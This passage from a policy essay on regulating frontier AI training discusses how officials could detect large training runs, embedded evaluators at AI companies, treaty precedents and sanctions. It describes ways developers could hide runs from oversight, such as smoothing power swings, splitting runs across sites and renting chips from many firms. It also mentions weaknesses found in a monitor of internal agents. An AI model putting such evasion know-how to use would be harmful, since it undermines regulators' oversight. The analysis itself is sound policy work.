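A high compute threshold is a sensible way to decide who must file a notice or run tests, but it is too loosely related to danger to define a crime.

Graded duties are a better remedy because they reduce the cost of mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 training runs, the medium setting wrongly flagged 19 harmless models. Those mistakes would cost $9.5 million if each flag led to $500,000 in extra tests, but $19 billion if each led to the deletion of a model worth $1 billion. A law should therefore require much stronger evidence for drastic measures such as deletion than for extra tests.

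Expiry dates help with rules that will age badly. Congress could make a compute threshold lapse after two years unless it voted to renew it. Mark and Scher recommend that licences expire, because a company might otherwise acquire a permanent entitlement. ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to give Parliament reasons for renewing an emergency direction, but it sets no maximum length for a suspension notice. However, a busy legislature may let a useful rule expire by accident. Basic security duties should therefore be permanent, since the need to protect dangerous weights is unlikely to disappear.

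Court review matters most when officials order a company to stop. ControlAI's draft provides no special appeal against a suspension notice or an emergency direction, so the company would have to use the ordinary procedure for challenging ministers' decisions. A better law would make a stop order lapse after a fixed period, for example 14 days, unless a judge confirmed it. Two weeks is a tolerable delay in a training run that takes months. The judge could ask how many tests the officials had run, what they had found and whether disconnecting the computers from the internet would have been enough, without being an expert on AI.

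## Detecting and enforcing duties on training

Officials can halt a training run only if they know about it, and outsiders see few signs of one, whereas a release is hard to miss. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a federal bill that Kwon and Casper examine, would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors at plants who can read monitoring data as it comes in.

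### Computing providers, power and chips

The larger a training run is, the more chips and power use there are to detect. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 of these chips. Including cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. A run of 10^25 operations would need a tenth as many chips and a tenth as much power, and newer chips would reduce both figures.

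A firm that rents out 32,000 chips for three months knows who is paying and can estimate how much computing the customer has done. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. But a provider usually cannot see what a customer is training, and may not be able to tell training from running a popular product. A customer could also rent 3,200 chips from each of ten firms, and only an authority that received all ten reports could work out the total. The largest developers often own their data centres or rent from companies that have invested in them, so the authority may have no independent provider to ask.

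Power use is harder to hide, because a 45-megawatt site needs a grid connection or its own generators, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. These signs show how much computing a site could do, but not what the computing is for. Large training runs make a site's power demand swing in a recognisable pattern, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) describes ways to smooth these swings, including giving the chips extra work during the pauses. An honest operator would do this to protect the grid, but it would also hide the pattern from anyone reading the meter.

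Chip sales are easier to record than most purchases because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Smuggling makes these records less complete. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median estimate would be enough for four training runs of 10^26 operations if one developer could collect all the chips. Chips could help detect smuggling if they could prove roughly where they are. A chip that answers a coded message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, since no signal travels faster than light. But a location check would not show whether the chip is being used for forbidden work.

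### Inspecting data centres

Finding out what chips are doing requires examining the computation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to check whether projects using thousands of advanced chips follow the rules, without exposing companies' secrets. They found six largely independent approaches: one uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use these approaches to verify compliance, but much of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested.

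An inspector can check a developer's records by repeating some of the work. The developer logs each job and saves checkpoints. The inspector then takes one checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training on the logged data and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If the developer has mislabelled ten of the 1,000 jobs in a log, an inspector who repeats 50 jobs chosen at random has a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten, and one who repeats 200 has an 89% chance. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would need checks like this.

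Inspectors cannot find a job that the developer never logged by repeating the logged ones. They would have to compare the log with the number of chips on the site and the power they used, and they would still miss a site they didn't know about. Security is easier to inspect, because inspectors only have to check whether the computers can reach the internet and who can copy the weights.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

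Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than an inspector who visits twice a year and sees what the company has prepared. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having such evaluators and called on governments to require them at other developers. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

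Anthropic has announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

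In October six METR employees received company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is also an evaluator. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require it to remove some sensitive details, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

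METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the fullest public account of what this kind of access reveals. The study began in August, before Amodei's promise, and ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

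METR's evaluators obtained information that no power meter could have provided. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR saw when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff, even if the company never released them. A regulator enforcing a rule on internal use would need that date. METR also read the private version of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

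METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline its requests. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. A government auditor could have insisted on finishing the check.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on it, but not to publish that evidence. On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the House of Commons business committee the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, but a regulator could read the evidence in confidence, as tax inspectors read company accounts.

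Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the answer is no because METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A member of the team that studied Anthropic had also declined a job offer from the company. Despite these ties, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. The lack of authority is harder to answer. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a worry that an inspector with legal powers would not have.

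OpenAI has not gone as far. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo Research (2026), in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, warns that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. Even limited access can be useful. In three weeks inside OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not confirmed this.

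### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about things that a company hides from its evaluators, such as a second cluster of chips or an instruction not to write down a test result. But an employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is illegal, and one who does realise may fear losing their career. California's special whistleblower protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an electrician who notices an unregistered data centre would have to rely on more general employment law.

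AI may also reduce the number of potential witnesses. If AI agents took over most of the work of training, a handful of people could run a project that now needs hundreds, and the agents would be unlikely to contact a regulator. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen only "signs of life" of AI making important contributions to training by itself.

### Why detection is getting harder

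All these methods work best on large training runs, but dangerous runs are getting smaller. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 3,600 in two years and 400 in four. A site with 400 chips would draw about half a megawatt, as much as many ordinary buildings.

An authority can respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and registering any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so an unregistered cluster would be of little use for exceeding it. But inspectors would have to keep track of many university departments and small companies, whose clusters each use about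 as much power as 20 homes.

Even that would miss much of the fine-tuning of published models. For a few thousand dollars, someone can rent eight chips for a week and perform about 2 × 10^21 operations. The cloud provider would see an ordinary customer, and someone who owned the chips would not need a provider. A regulator would probably learn of the dangerous model only when someone published or used it.

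Developers can also divide a large run between several sites. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that groups of chips can train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results, which cuts the traffic between them about 500-fold. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over about two dozen sites. A run of 10^26 operations spread over 20 sites would need 1,600 chips and a little over two megawatts at each. Hiding it would still be difficult, because somebody has to buy all the chips and connect the sites. Volunteers who pool computers over ordinary internet connections avoid both problems, but Epoch AI found that the largest volunteer runs were about a thousand times smaller than those of leading companies.

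Domestic inspectors cannot visit chips in another country. Spies and satellites may find a large data centre there, but an authority that wants to know what happens inside needs the other government's consent, which in practice means a treaty.

### The record of two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans even holding such weapons, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, an original member, secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, beginning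 with the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate. Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last of them.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention did much less well with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but international investigators found that its air force later used sarin and chlorine. In 2018 a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed, and that Russia had never declared, poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. Any member of the convention can demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but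 none is known to have done so.

Inspectors might not have stopped the Soviet germ programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention began after the Cold War, when the countries with the largest stockpiles had already agreed to get rid of them, and chemical stockpiles are easier to inspect than germs. Destroying thousands of tonnes of nerve agent takes years and a special plant, but a laboratory can destroy its germs in an afternoon and grow them again from one hidden vial.

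Inspectors could do a good deal to confirm what a declared data centre is training, much as they can inspect a chemical plant. But they could hardly prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model, because a file of weights, like a vial, is easy to hide. The Soviet case also suggests that defectors and accidents can expose what governments hide. Similarly, Hugging Face announced a break-in before OpenAI traced it to an unreleased OpenAI prototype. But regulators cannot rely on a defector or an accident to expose a hidden model in time.

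Both treaties bind states, which can refuse inspectors if they accept some diplomatic consequences. A company that refuses a domestic regulator faces search warrants and courts. A national law on training is therefore easier to enforce against domestic companies than a treaty would be against a hostile government.

### Choosing a sanction

Fines are the simplest sanction, but they deter a company only if they are large compared with what it gains by breaking the rule and the authority catches it often enough. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. If the chance of detection were 10%, a company that cared only about money would still break any rule that cost more than $150 million to obey. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, which the same company takes in about every half hour. A fine also leaves the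 model on the company's servers, and most tuners could not pay a large fine.

An order to stop a training run addresses the danger directly. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a mistaken order that left 32,000 chips idle for 14 days would cost about $21.5 million, or less if the company could use them for something else. That loss is bearable when the alternative is a badly isolated agent with hacking skills. But the company would still have its latest checkpoint and could copy it to another site and resume training there. To prevent that, officials would have to monitor the company's other chips as well, or order firms that rent out chips to refuse the work.

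American regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete face recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. Deleting a model removes a copy that a thief might steal, but officials cannot be sure it was the only one. The company also keeps its data, code and staff, so it can train a similar model again, perhaps more cheaply. Deletion also destroys evidence and cannot be undone, so until a court has heard the case, it would be better to encrypt the weights and divide the key between the company and the court, so that neither could use the model alone.

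Personal liability can deter executives who might treat a company fine as a business expense. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American chief executives must certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A law could similarly require an AI executive to sign the notice of a training run and the statement of how the company protects its weights. Personal liability suits lies and defiance of orders, which are easy to attribute to a person, better than accidents, where the relevant knowledge is often spread over several teams. Staff who feared prosecution after an honest mistake might also stop writing down their concerns, leaving evaluators and investigators with fewer records.

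### Duties that can survive imperfect detection

Suppose an authority can carry out 100 inspections a year. If its rules apply to ten large companies, it can visit each of them ten times. If they apply to 10,000 people who tune models, each has a 1% chance of a visit. The large companies are also easier to find and have more to lose.

Companies have less reason to evade some duties than others. A company training a general-purpose model can file a notice at almost no expense, so it would gain little by hiding a training run. Protecting the model's weights costs more, but the company already wants to keep them from competitors. A ban gives a company a much stronger reason to hide its training, because it would otherwise lose the model's entire value and companies that obey lose business to those that don't.

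Partial compliance is also more useful for some duties than for others. If nine of ten companies file notices, officials know about those nine companies' runs, but if nine of ten obey a ban, the tenth may still build the dangerous model. Security duties are somewhere between the two. A thief will look for the company with the worst protection, but a small group of companies that inspectors visit often is much less likely to include one that nobody has checked.

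The defender can comply with notice and security duties and keep repairing its customers' software. A small defender might fall below the thresholds, but it could register voluntarily if customers or insurers asked for proof that it was careful. Under a ban, the defender would have to stop, move abroad or risk being caught violating it.

An attacker will ignore both a ban on training and a duty to notify the authorities of large training runs, but the duty could still help officials find the attacker. Once honest developers have reported their large runs, an unexplained order for 32,000 chips is a good reason to investigate. The authority could then stop the run because no notice was filed, without first proving what the run was for. A ban would give prosecutors another charge, although if they can prove the attacker's plan, they may already be able to charge conspiracy or preparation for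 terrorism.

A ban limited to the largest training runs would be much easier to enforce than one on every dangerous model, since few companies can afford such runs and their data centres are visible in satellite images. For people who think that a single superintelligent system could be fatal, even a ban that might fail could be worth having. The ban would become harder to enforce each year as training came to need less computing power, so its supporters would have to use the time to make models safer or negotiate a treaty, for example.

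Duties on large companies would not apply directly to someone who fine-tunes an existing model. A general ban would, but the police could enforce it only by waiting for tips or searching private computers, and they would mostly find curious or careless people. It is more practical to act before that person has the model's weights, by requiring large developers to protect them and by reviewing powerful models before anyone publishes them. For models that are already public, regulators can ask hosting sites to remove dangerous versions, and can prosecute people who use them to commit crimes.
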